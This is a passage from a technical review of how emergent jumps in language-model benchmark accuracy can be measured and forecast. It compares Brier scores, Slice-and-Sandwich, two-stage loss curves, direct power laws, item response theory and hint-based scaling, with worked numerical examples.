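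An accuracy near 0% on four-option questions means that the model did not produce valid answers. Picking the largest of the four option shares would have given these runs an accuracy of about 25%. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether the model puts its probability on the listed letters, which affects the listed total much more than the shares. A Brier score calculated from option shares might not have separated them. The experiment shows that a jump can remain under a continuous score, but it gives little information about the model's knowledge of the 57 subjects.

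A third experiment, on English grammar, does not have this problem. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. They tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different results. With six layers, most of the 80 runs always followed the correct rule, while some always followed the wrong one. With three layers, the runs formed a single group that followed the correct rule around 70% of the time.

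#### What this means for a curve with one run per size

Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs would rise in equal steps of 17 points, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A developer who trained one model per size would not see this steady rise, because each result would be either 5% or 90%.

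If the runs are independent, about 57% of such developers would see one clean jump from 5% to 90%, with the first success anywhere from the second size to the fifth. Another 41% would see at least one larger model do worse than a smaller one. The remaining 2% would see no change. A published "emergence scale" could therefore depend partly on luck, even though the jump in each developer's own models would be real.

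Forecasting then requires estimating both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Even if both estimates are perfect, the outcome of one expensive run remains uncertain. At the third size in the example, the run would be as likely to fail as to succeed, and using a continuous score would not change those odds.

It is unclear how far these results apply to full-scale pretraining, because the models trained from scratch were tiny and the Qwen runs all started from the same pretrained model. Du and colleagues' three models began to improve on MMLU at nearly the same loss. That would be a surprising coincidence if this loss varied a lot from run to run, but it is possible with only three runs.

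The study does help to reconcile some conflicting findings that Berti and colleagues describe. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found gradual curves on all twelve, with some stretches where larger models did worse. An average over thousands of models can change gradually even if many model families jump, as long as they jump at different sizes. By contrast, Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *OLMES*, found sudden transitions in an experiment with controlled mixtures of web text and invented biographies. The transitions occurred both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased, and they remained when the team measured validation loss, which is continuous.

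### Sharpness and unpredictability

The 2022 definition required a rise to be both sharp and unpredictable. Much of the disagreement arises because each side has better evidence about one of these properties than about the other.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo make a strong case that scoring can account for sharp rises when an answer has several parts and all must be right. They did not show that the rises they examined were predictable. They could have tested this directly by forecasting the 175-billion-parameter model's results from the three smaller GPT-3 models, but the paper contains no such forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related objection in Quanta Magazine that they had not explained how to tell in advance which scores will improve abruptly, or when.

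Du and colleagues have better evidence for unpredictability. On MMLU, neither accuracy nor the probability of the correct option showed any improvement before the threshold, and the early fall in the Brier score was not a reliable sign of improvement. After the threshold, the climb was gradual, so their results are weak evidence for sharpness. The clearest examples of sharp changes under continuous scores come from the controlled experiments with random seeds and biographies. A jump also remains in Wu and Lo's target-conditioned Brier score.

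A continuous score can therefore fail as an early warning even when it changes gradually. An evaluator who followed the Brier score of Du and colleagues' models until their loss fell to 2.2 would have seen it improve towards 0.75 while the models learned nothing measurable about the answers. The evaluator could not have told from the score alone whether this steady improvement would continue for another trillion tokens or was about to turn into real ability.

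## Predicting a jump by separating easy and hard questions

A score may stay flat as models grow because two opposing trends cancel out in the average. If small models are getting better at some questions and worse at others, an evaluator might be able to predict a later rise by scoring the two groups separately. Wu and Lo tested this idea in a 2024 paper, published at ICLR in 2025. It is the most direct attempt so far to use a Brier-type score to predict a jump that accuracy does not reveal in advance.

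### Two trends that cancel out

Wu and Lo tested 56 open base models from families such as Pythia, OPT, Llama and Qwen. They used six multiple-choice tasks on which accuracy stays low and then climbs as training compute increases. These were MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks on arithmetic, questions in Persian, Hindu mythology, combinations of concepts, and analogies. For each task they chose an emergence threshold, the compute at which accuracy begins to climb. It was about 3 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for the Persian questions.

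They then ranked the questions by difficulty. A question counted as easy if the models below the threshold had a high average target-conditioned Brier score on it. This variant of the score uses only the correct option's share of the probability, and higher is better. Splitting MMLU into ten equal groups gives about 1,404 questions per group.

Below the threshold, scores on the easiest group of questions rose and then fell, which Wu and Lo call inverted-U scaling, while scores on the hardest group fell and then rose, which they call U-shaped scaling. These changes roughly offset each other, so the average stayed flat. Near the threshold, scores on the easy questions began to rise again, and with both groups improving, the average rose sharply.

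The paper lists individual MMLU questions with the share each of three Pythia models assigned to each option. EleutherAI trained these models on the same data in the same order. The table gives the share for the correct option.

| Question | Group | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is made from cacao seeds? | Easiest | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Which structure is part of the small intestine? | Easiest | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
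| What does static equilibrium require? | Easiest | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| What changes when light reflects from a smooth surface? | Hardest | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| What do all fresh impact craters have in common? | Hardest | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Wu and Lo connect the results on easy questions to double descent, a known pattern in which performance first improves with model size, then gets worse, then improves again. They attribute the results on hard questions to distraction. The smallest models guess, somewhat larger ones process the question just well enough to favor a plausible wrong option, and still larger ones avoid that option.

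The pattern does not hold on every task. On the analogy task, the U shape was very mild, and performance on the easiest questions was still getting worse when the models reached the threshold. On three tasks where accuracy improves steadily with scale (ARC, HellaSwag and a BIG-bench task on understanding short narratives), performance on most groups of questions simply improved.

### What a popular wrong option reveals

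One of the hard MMLU questions, on the second law of thermodynamics, asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Another option is from hot to cold without external energy. Heat does flow that way, so a model that overlooks the word "doesn't" would tend to choose this option. Wu and Lo think small models overlook it.

A model that makes this mistake understands the physics of heat but misunderstands the question. It scores zero on accuracy, the same as a model that understands neither. The target-conditioned Brier score does not separate the two models either, so an evaluator has to look at the share of probability on each option.

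A biology question in the hardest group seems to work the same way. It uses the word "EXCEPT" to ask which trait natural enemies have *not* helped to shape. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave a probability of 0.49 to chemical defenses, an obvious product of natural enemies, and 0.04 to the correct answer, a form of courtship display. If many questions in a benchmark depend on a negation, a model that learns to handle negation could correct many of its answers at once, raising its accuracy sharply without any new knowledge of physics or biology.

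A wrong option may also be popular because the model favors the letter B regardless of the text beside it, and MMLU scores from models this small are mostly noise. An evaluator could test whether the model ignores "doesn't" by deleting the word and by shuffling the options. If the model does ignore it, the probabilities should barely change after the deletion, and the same wrong option should stay popular under a new letter.

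### Which jumps survive the change of score

Wu and Lo first pooled all the questions and checked whether the jumps disappear under a continuous score. They calculated the target-conditioned Brier score in two ways, from option shares and from raw probabilities.

| Task | Accuracy | Score from option shares | Score from raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps |
| Arithmetic | Jumps | Jumps | Smooth |
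| Persian questions | Jumps | Smooth | Smooth |

Du and colleagues also found that MMLU's turning point remained under continuous scores. The other two rows fit Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that dividing by the listed total weakens the relationship with compute.

However, the smoother version is less useful for predicting accuracy. Across all the models, its Pearson correlation with accuracy was 0.96 on MMLU, 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.60 on the Persian questions, compared with 0.99, 1.00 and 0.88 for the version based on option shares. On hard arithmetic and Persian questions, the models gave every listed option a raw probability close to zero, so the score stayed near its minimum of −1 whether the models were guessing or strongly preferred a wrong option. Wu and Lo therefore kept the option shares, so they still had two jumps to predict.

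### How Slice-and-Sandwich works

The paper's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, predicts the accuracy of models above the threshold using only data from models below it. In this part of the paper, M is the base-10 logarithm of training compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, so M = 1.5 is about 3 × 10²² FLOP and M = 3 is 10²⁴ FLOP.

1. **Group.** Sort the questions by difficulty and divide them into three equal groups. Three large groups are less noisy than ten small ones.
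2. **Fit.** Fit one curve to the easy group's target-conditioned Brier score as a function of M and another to the hard group's. The easy curve is a polynomial of degree 5, which can rise, fall and rise again. The hard curve is a polynomial of degree 2, a parabola, which can fall and then rise.
3. **Average.** Extend both curves past the threshold and take the midpoint as the forecast for the whole benchmark. The middle group plays no part, because its scores were close to the overall average anyway.
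4. **Convert.** Fit a straight line relating accuracy to the overall score among the small models, and use it to turn the forecast score into a forecast accuracy. Then add a constant so that the method's average prediction for the small models matches their average accuracy.

In a hypothetical example, the extended curves predict scores of −0.20 for the easy group and −0.50 for the hard group at some larger scale, so the midpoint is −0.35. If the line fitted to the small models is accuracy = 0.87 + 1.1 × score, the forecast accuracy is about 48% before the constant is applied. The same line gives 25% for a model that guesses, which scores −0.5625.

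The midpoint helps because the two curves tend to be wrong in opposite directions. Wu and Lo found that the degree-5 curve was either accurate or too high, while the parabola was either accurate or too low.

### Results against the baseline

Wu and Lo compared their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy as a function of compute. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid's forecast was decent, but only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the acceleration. On the analogy task, accuracy among the small models was declining slightly. The sigmoid predicted a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise, though a somewhat larger one than occurred.

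The paper shows these comparisons as plots and gives no average errors or uncertainty ranges. The plots show that the MMLU forecast turns upward at roughly the right place, but not whether it is typically off by 3 percentage points or 10. Readers therefore can't compare the method directly with the forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues, who did report their errors.

The sigmoid is also a weak baseline because it is fitted only to the accuracy of models that are close to guessing, which contains almost no information about how accuracy will change afterward. A harder test would be a comparison with a polynomial fitted to the target-conditioned Brier score of the whole benchmark, which the paper does not include. On the Persian questions, where that score is already smooth, dividing the questions into groups may add little.

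Wu and Lo also tried a simpler method called Hard-Lift, which takes the parabola for the hard questions alone and shifts it up or down to meet the overall score at the threshold. Hard-Lift beat the sigmoid on two of the three main tasks, MMLU and the Persian questions, and lost to it on arithmetic. Since a single rising parabola was enough to win on those two tasks, it is unclear how much of the predicted rise came from the data and how much from the choice of curve.

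### How much of the forecast was built in

Wu and Lo set the threshold by eye, on plots that already showed the jump. A forecaster whose models all perform at chance does not know whether the next model will pass the threshold or whether that will take ten more orders of magnitude of compute. The paper partly addresses this by lowering the cut-off, which removes the models closest to the jump. At the lowest cut-off, the largest model in the fit had at most 40% of the compute originally allowed. Most of the forecasts kept their shape, but the MMLU forecast at the middle cut-off did not when fitted with a degree-5 curve, the paper's standard choice. Wu and Lo do not determine how close to the threshold the small models must come for the forecast to be reliable.

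Wu and Lo also chose the degrees of the polynomials after looking at the results, to suit the shapes they had observed. According to their appendix, those observations included both groups improving *past* the threshold, so the forecast that scores will rise there was not blind. Other degrees worked less well. For the easy group, degree 3 worked on MMLU and arithmetic but was too flat on the Persian questions. Degree 7 for the easy group and degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group did not forecast well. Changing the number of groups to five or seven made little difference.

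Another problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that a parabola rises faster and faster once it has turned upward, whether or not the models' scores do. Suppose the hard group's score reaches its lowest point, −0.80, at M = 0.5 and recovers to −0.70 at M = 1.5. The parabola through these points predicts −0.18 at M = 3. If the score had recovered only to −0.75, the parabola would predict −0.49. After averaging and conversion to accuracy with the line in the earlier example, this difference of 0.05 in the data changes the forecast by about 17 percentage points. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the first parabola also predicts a score above zero, which is impossible.

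The method has also been tested only on jumps that happened. The paper reports no Slice-and-Sandwich forecasts for ARC, HellaSwag or the narrative task, and none for a task on which every model still performs at chance, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown. Wu and Lo advise against relying on any single method because of the risk of false positives and false negatives.

### Whether sorting creates the trends

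The most serious doubt is whether the two trends are real. Wu and Lo measured each question's difficulty on the same models whose scores they then plotted and fitted, which can make trends appear opposed when they are not. The argument that follows does not come from the paper or from a published critic.

Suppose three models of increasing size answer a four-option test at chance. On each question, each model gives the most probability to a randomly chosen option and divides the rest evenly among the other three. The first and third models give their top option 0.30, and the second gives it 0.70. An evaluator then ranks the questions by the models' average target-conditioned Brier score. Because the second model's probabilities are by far the most uneven, its scores determine which questions rank as easiest, and the easiest quarter of the test consists of exactly those questions on which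 its top option happened to be correct.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the favorite option | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score on the "easy" quarter | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| Score on the other questions | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.56 |
| Score on the whole test | −0.56 | −0.63 | −0.56 |

The questions classed as easy show an inverted U and the others show a U, while the average hardly moves. These curves come entirely from changes in how confident the models were in their guesses, since all the questions are equally hard and no model has learned or forgotten anything.

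The published Pythia examples are compatible with this explanation. Across the twelve MMLU questions listed in the paper, the highest option share averages 0.44 for the smallest model, 0.57 for the middle one and 0.33 for the largest. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, is close to giving every option 0.25. Its "recovery" on the hard questions, such as from 0.02 to 0.14 on impact craters, may mean only that it no longer strongly favors one option. Wu and Lo picked these questions to illustrate the two shapes, so they are not a fair sample, but the full set of shares would show whether the explanation is right.

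Rounding probably adds to the noise. On all twelve questions, the smallest model's shares are consistent with log-likelihoods that differ by whole numbers. For example, a gap of exactly 1 between one option and the other three gives shares of 0.48 and 0.17, both of which appear repeatedly. The likely cause is that Wu and Lo ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which cannot store fractions in numbers above 1,024. Some of the smallest model's apparent preferences may therefore be rounding errors.

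Other evidence suggests that small models are a poor basis for ranking MMLU questions. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a blog post about a competition to design tests for the early stages of training, uses multiple-choice MMLU as an example of a benchmark with no meaningful signal for small models. A version in which models complete a text separated the models earlier and more clearly. If the multiple-choice results are mostly noise, a ranking of the questions based on them is partly due to chance.

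Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. The constructed example has only three models, and most of the luck would average out across dozens of independent guessers. Wu and Lo also repeated the grouping with accuracy instead of the Brier score, and accuracy on the hardest groups stayed close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Sorting lowers accuracy on the hardest tenth of questions even when every model guesses, to about 4% with 10 independent models but only to about 12% with 30. For accuracy to stay near zero across many models, they must make the same mistakes. Wu and Lo believe that tempting wrong options cause this, but a shared preference for one letter would have the same effect, and such a preference is likely among models from the same family.

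The tasks without a jump also provide some support for Wu and Lo. The U and inverted U did not appear on those tasks, so sorting questions by difficulty doesn't always produce them. The narrative task is the best comparison because it comes from the same collection as five of the six tasks that jumped. ARC and HellaSwag are weaker comparisons. The usual software scores them on the text of the options but scores MMLU on the option letters, and confidence may change differently with scale in the two formats.

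To separate the explanations, an evaluator could rank the questions using half of the small model families and plot the scores of the other half. Trends caused by luck would vanish, leaving those caused by the questions. Families that tend to pick the same letters could still produce misleading trends, so the evaluator should also shuffle the options. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page already publishes question-level results for 150 models, which could be used for the ranking. These results record only whether each answer was right, so the evaluator would still have to run the second half of the models to get their option shares.

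Nobody appears to have published this test or an independent replication of Slice-and-Sandwich, although a limited search could have missed one. The forecasts show that the method can fit a known jump using data from below it, which the sigmoid could not do on MMLU, but until such work is published they are weak evidence that the method would predict an unknown jump.

### Tasks with written answers

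Slice-and-Sandwich needs a continuous score that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones and converts reliably to accuracy. Wu and Lo looked for such a score on a BIG-bench task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word and writes the answer. The share of exactly correct answers jumps on this task. Token edit distance improved at first and then stopped improving, and it barely separated the three difficulty groups. They also tried a measure of how similar the written answer is in meaning to the correct one, set to zero if the answer contains any character that the correct one lacks. This measure separated the groups, and the scores of all three rose, fell and rose again. But it was so loosely related to exact accuracy that even a perfect forecast of it would have been little help in predicting how many words a larger model could unscramble.

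## Forecasting accuracy through intermediate scores

Slice-and-Sandwich extrapolates a score that changes gradually and then converts the result to accuracy. More ordinary forecasts follow the same two steps, usually with the loss or probability of the correct answer as the intermediate score. These forecasts often ignore the wrong options in the first step, even though the probabilities of those options help determine whether the model answers correctly.

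### The two-stage forecast

Meta forecast multiple-choice results for its Llama 3 models in two stages. As Krajewski and colleagues describe the method, Meta first related training compute to the normalized negative log-likelihood of the correct option, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that into accuracy. Also in 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues proposed training a "ladder" of small models to work out both relationships cheaply. Truong and colleagues write the two steps as

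task loss ≈ α × compute^(−β) + γ

accuracy ≈ a × σ(b × (task loss − l₀)) + c

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Task loss measures how well the model predicts the benchmark's correct answers, as opposed to general text. In the second equation, c is the accuracy of a model with a very high loss, usually close to guessing, and a is how far accuracy can rise above that. The rise is half complete at a loss of l₀, and b sets how steep it is.

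A forecaster can fit the loss curve to models that still score at chance, because their task loss may already be falling, but the accuracy curve is harder to fit to these models. The table shows two made-up accuracy curves for a four-option test, both rising from 25% towards 100%. The steeper curve has b = −5 and its midpoint at a loss of 1.0, and the flatter curve has b = −4 and its midpoint at a loss of 0.85.

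| Task loss | Accuracy, steeper curve | Accuracy, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 1.8 | 26.3% | 26.6% |
| 1.6 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 51.6% |

A developer whose small models have losses of 1.6 or more could not tell the curves apart, even on a test as long as MMLU, where random error is about 0.4 percentage points. But the curves' forecasts differ by 11 points at a loss of 1.0. Truong and colleagues add that the fit is sensitive to the fitting procedure's starting values and settings.

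Even if the accuracy curve is right, it can magnify errors in the forecast loss. On the steeper curve, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by less than 1 point at a loss of 1.6, but by almost 5 points at a loss of 1.0.

One remedy is to fit the accuracy curve only to models that already beat guessing. Another is to borrow the curve from other developers' models, which assumes that the same task loss means the same accuracy in both sets of models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers behind Delphi, an open series of base models with increasing training compute, borrowed a curve in 2026 to forecast their largest model's accuracy because all their models were at chance.

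### How the wrong options affect the accuracy curve

That assumption can fail because task loss doesn't measure the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose models from two developers both give each correct answer a raw probability of 0.37, for a task loss of 1.0. In one model, the strongest wrong option always has a probability of 0.2, so the model answers every question correctly. In the other, the strongest wrong option has a probability of 0.4 on half the questions, so accuracy is 50%. A curve that predicts accuracy from task loss alone can't predict both results.

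The accuracy curve reflects how the models used to fit it assigned probability to the wrong options. The relationship between task loss and accuracy may well hold for a larger model with the same architecture and training data, but a new data mixture that made common misconceptions more probable could alter it without changing the task loss.

Replacing task loss with the Brier score should make the accuracy curve more precise, because the Brier score includes the probability on each wrong option. Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves relating several scores to the accuracy of the models they had trained. The table gives each fit's typical error, in percentage points, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. C4 is a large collection of web text.

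| Benchmark | From the Brier score | From the log-likelihood of the correct option | From loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| SciQ | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| PIQA | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The Brier score has the smallest error on three benchmarks and ties on PIQA. The log-likelihood of the correct option does slightly worse than general-text loss on three of the four. The differences are small, though, and all these errors come from models used in the fit, so they don't show which score would best predict a larger model's performance.

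Krajewski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is unlikely to limit a forecast. They assume that every score is about equally easy to extrapolate from compute, and cite work by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues. But as they summarize it, that work shows that a model's losses on different data sets can predict one another. It doesn't follow that the Brier score behaves the same way, especially since dividing by the listed total weakens the correlation with compute on individual questions. A forecaster who switches to the Brier score may get a better accuracy curve but have more trouble extrapolating the score from compute.

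### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues prefer to skip the intermediate score and model the negative logarithm of accuracy directly as a power law in compute. They compared this approach with two-stage forecasts that used the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer as the intermediate score, fitting every method to the same smaller models and testing it on the same larger ones.

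| Method | Average error, percentage points | Average error relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct curve with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The power law's error averaged 2.0 points over all twelve of the team's benchmarks and about 1.5 points over the six multiple-choice ones, so this comparison probably leaves out most of the tests with written answers.

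Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to compounding, in which the accuracy curve magnifies mistakes in the forecast loss. They write that the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better but extrapolated worse. On average, however, the power law fitted the smaller models best, explaining 98.6% of the variation in their accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the S-shaped two-stage forecast and 94.3% for the straight-line one. Part of the two-stage method's disadvantage may therefore come from a poorer fit, and a better choice of curve or score might reduce it.

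Adding a bend also hurts accuracy less than the averages suggest. The curve with a bend was more accurate than the simple power law on six of the twelve benchmarks and less accurate on the other six. Its average error was higher mainly because of a few large errors, such as 8.1 points on grade-school math, where the power law's error was 5.6.

The team extended the law to models that differ in how many tokens they see per parameter:

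−log(Q) = A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled as in the simpler law. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants for the benchmark. The team held out the runs with the most compute and those with the most tokens per parameter, and predicted their accuracy with an average error of 1.8 points.

The only information the direct law uses about the wrong options is whether one of them beat the correct answer. It also lacks calibrated prediction intervals, as its developers acknowledge. If a larger model misses the forecast by 6 points, an evaluator therefore can't tell from the law alone whether that is an ordinary error or a jump in accuracy.

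### Learning from other training runs

Any fixed formula will suit some tasks better than others. The usual evidence is Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that only 39% of cases followed a simple linear trend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as showing that only a minority of downstream scaling laws extrapolate reliably, although the 39% figure counts only straight-line trends.

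Lourie, Hu and Cho, with two other researchers, have since developed a forecasting method that uses a neural network with 19.5 million parameters instead of a formula (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network's inputs are a model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Two models with the same average loss can have different losses on individual tokens, and the network can use those differences.

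The team trained the network on 144 public training runs, which combined 24 data sets with six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had results on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network received the accuracies from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves that predicted accuracy from average loss, even though the curves were given the model's true future loss. On models from other families, including one with a different architecture, the curves' error was about four times as large as on new random seeds of familiar models. The relationship between loss and accuracy evidently doesn't transfer well between families.

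A second version of the network received only past accuracies and the amount of training, not token probabilities. The table shows average errors in percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Always predicting the task's average accuracy in training runs | S-shaped curve from loss | Network with past accuracies only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
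| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement over the curves comes from tracking the run's own accuracy. The token probabilities halve the remaining error on HellaSwag but contribute little on MMLU, where small models mostly guess. The method is therefore less promising for predicting when a model will first rise above guessing, since accuracy before that point contains almost no information.

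The network's forecasts include a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time, close to the intended 80%. The network also picked the better of two training configurations in 76.6% of comparisons. But a user has to complete the first fifth of the large model's training before making a forecast, and the network's inputs don't include the probabilities on wrong options.

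### Following an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues also look beyond average loss, but they use text about the task itself. They give a model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones.

The team computes ten measures at each token. These include the probability of the expert's token, its rank among all possible tokens, and whether it is among the model's top five. Another is the probability the model puts on its own first choice when that differs from the expert's token. Each measure can be combined with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as by rarity, giving 80 possible scores. The forecaster chooses among them by fitting each to early checkpoints and checking how well it extrapolates to slightly later ones.

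The team tested forecasts of accuracy on OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They used checkpoints from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points with the chosen scores, 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with compute.

The results vary widely by benchmark. On MMLU, the errors were 0.1 points with the chosen score, 3.6 with loss and 5.8 with compute. On ARC-Easy they were 4.9, 0.1 and 3.6, in the same order. The chosen scores gave the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. Each benchmark has only one target checkpoint, so an error of 0.1 may be mostly luck.

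This test also seems to cover only the second step of a forecast, the curve that maps each score to accuracy. The team tested the first step separately by extrapolating the scores over about four times the compute on six harder benchmarks. The average error was 3% of the range that each score covered during training.

The method compares the expert's token with every other token the model might write, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice list have no special role. This could help with tests that require written answers, which have no such list. However, the team has not yet shown that the scores can forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tests where early warning would be most useful.

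### Separating a model's ability from a question's difficulty

Averaging over a benchmark hides the fact that its questions become solvable at different scales. Truong and colleagues model this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

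chance of a correct answer = σ(d × (θ − z))

θ ≈ a × log(compute) + b

A forecaster extrapolates θ to the larger model, calculates the chance of success on each question and averages the results. In the constructed example below, both benchmarks have five questions, each with a discrimination of 4. On one benchmark, every question has a difficulty of 2. On the other, the difficulties are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

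| Ability | Average score, equal difficulties | Average score, spread difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the average score jumps on the first benchmark and rises steadily on the second. A benchmark's average score can therefore jump without a jump in ability. A forecaster who knew in advance how difficult the questions were could predict the jump in score.

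Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints of models from Magnusson and colleagues' *DataDecide* experiment, using 37,682 questions. They estimated the questions' difficulties from models trained on five of the 25 text collections. For the other 20 collections, they estimated each checkpoint's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They then predicted which of any two collections would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model.

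One version of the test used right-or-wrong answers, and the other used the probability of the correct option. How each compared with an ordinary two-stage forecast depended on the benchmark.

- On MMLU and both ARC sets, item response theory with probabilities did about as well as the two-stage forecast with probabilities, and both beat the versions that used accuracy.
- On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, item response theory with probabilities did best.
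- On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no usable trend.

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to the similarity of the questions. The estimated difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, against 0.55 on ARC's Challenge set, so additional questions added little information about how models differed. This is a problem for predicting jumps, because questions of similar difficulty are also the ones models are most likely to start answering correctly at the same scale.

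The method also needs estimates of question difficulty based on earlier models' results. No such estimates exist for a new test that every existing model fails. In one experiment, the team estimated abilities from ARC's Easy set and used them to trace how accuracy rises on the Challenge set. This worked because difficulty estimates for the Challenge questions were already available from other models' results.

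The calculation uses only the probability of the correct option, so which wrong option is most probable does not affect the result. The formula also assumes that a very weak model has almost no chance of being right, but random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues tackle the lack of signal directly by making the test easier. They add a hint level H, which is zero for the original test, and measure small models at many levels. They create the hints in three ways:

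- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

The team found that accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and that giving a model more help had much the same effect as making it larger. It therefore fitted one surface to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃))

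C is the logarithm of compute or of model size. F is a minimum score, which lets accuracy stay flat before it begins to rise. A and L are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. The forecaster fits the surface to small models at every hint level, then uses it to predict the accuracy of a larger model at H = 0.

A simplified example sets A to 1 and both F and L to 0, with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = −47.

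| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy at H = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 99% |

Without hints, both small models would score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. With hints, the gap between their scores shows how much compute helps, and results at other hint levels show how much the hints help. These two effects together determine the 27% figure for the large model, provided compute and hints keep trading off at the same rate down to H = 0.

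The best results come from the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The team used logit mixing on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 points of the true value, 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after the team added models trained with up to 10²² FLOP.

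Random variation between training runs greatly affected forecast accuracy. The team averaged results over three random seeds for each amount of compute except the largest. With only the original seeds, the average error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

Hints also helped on families of models that had further training after pretraining. On AIME, a mathematics competition, two small Qwen2.5 models provided so little data that an ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across the team's main tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

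The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because an S-shaped curve fitted to scores near zero is a weak baseline. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, because the paper treats forecasts for them as trivial. Those forecasts would be useful for finding false alarms. An appendix covers all the pairs of families and tests.

All the tests had written answers, so there were no listed wrong options. A multiple-choice version could remove the wrong options one at a time, most tempting first, and record how accuracy changes. The evaluator would have to correct for guessing at every step, because a shorter list makes a correct guess more likely. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't test a multiple-choice version.

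### Teaching small models the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that finetuning small models on a task makes accuracy begin to rise at a higher pretraining loss, which a weaker model can reach. More finetuning data raises this threshold further. A forecaster can measure the threshold with several amounts of data and extrapolate to where it would be with almost none.

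The team describes accuracy as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × log(D)ᵅ + C

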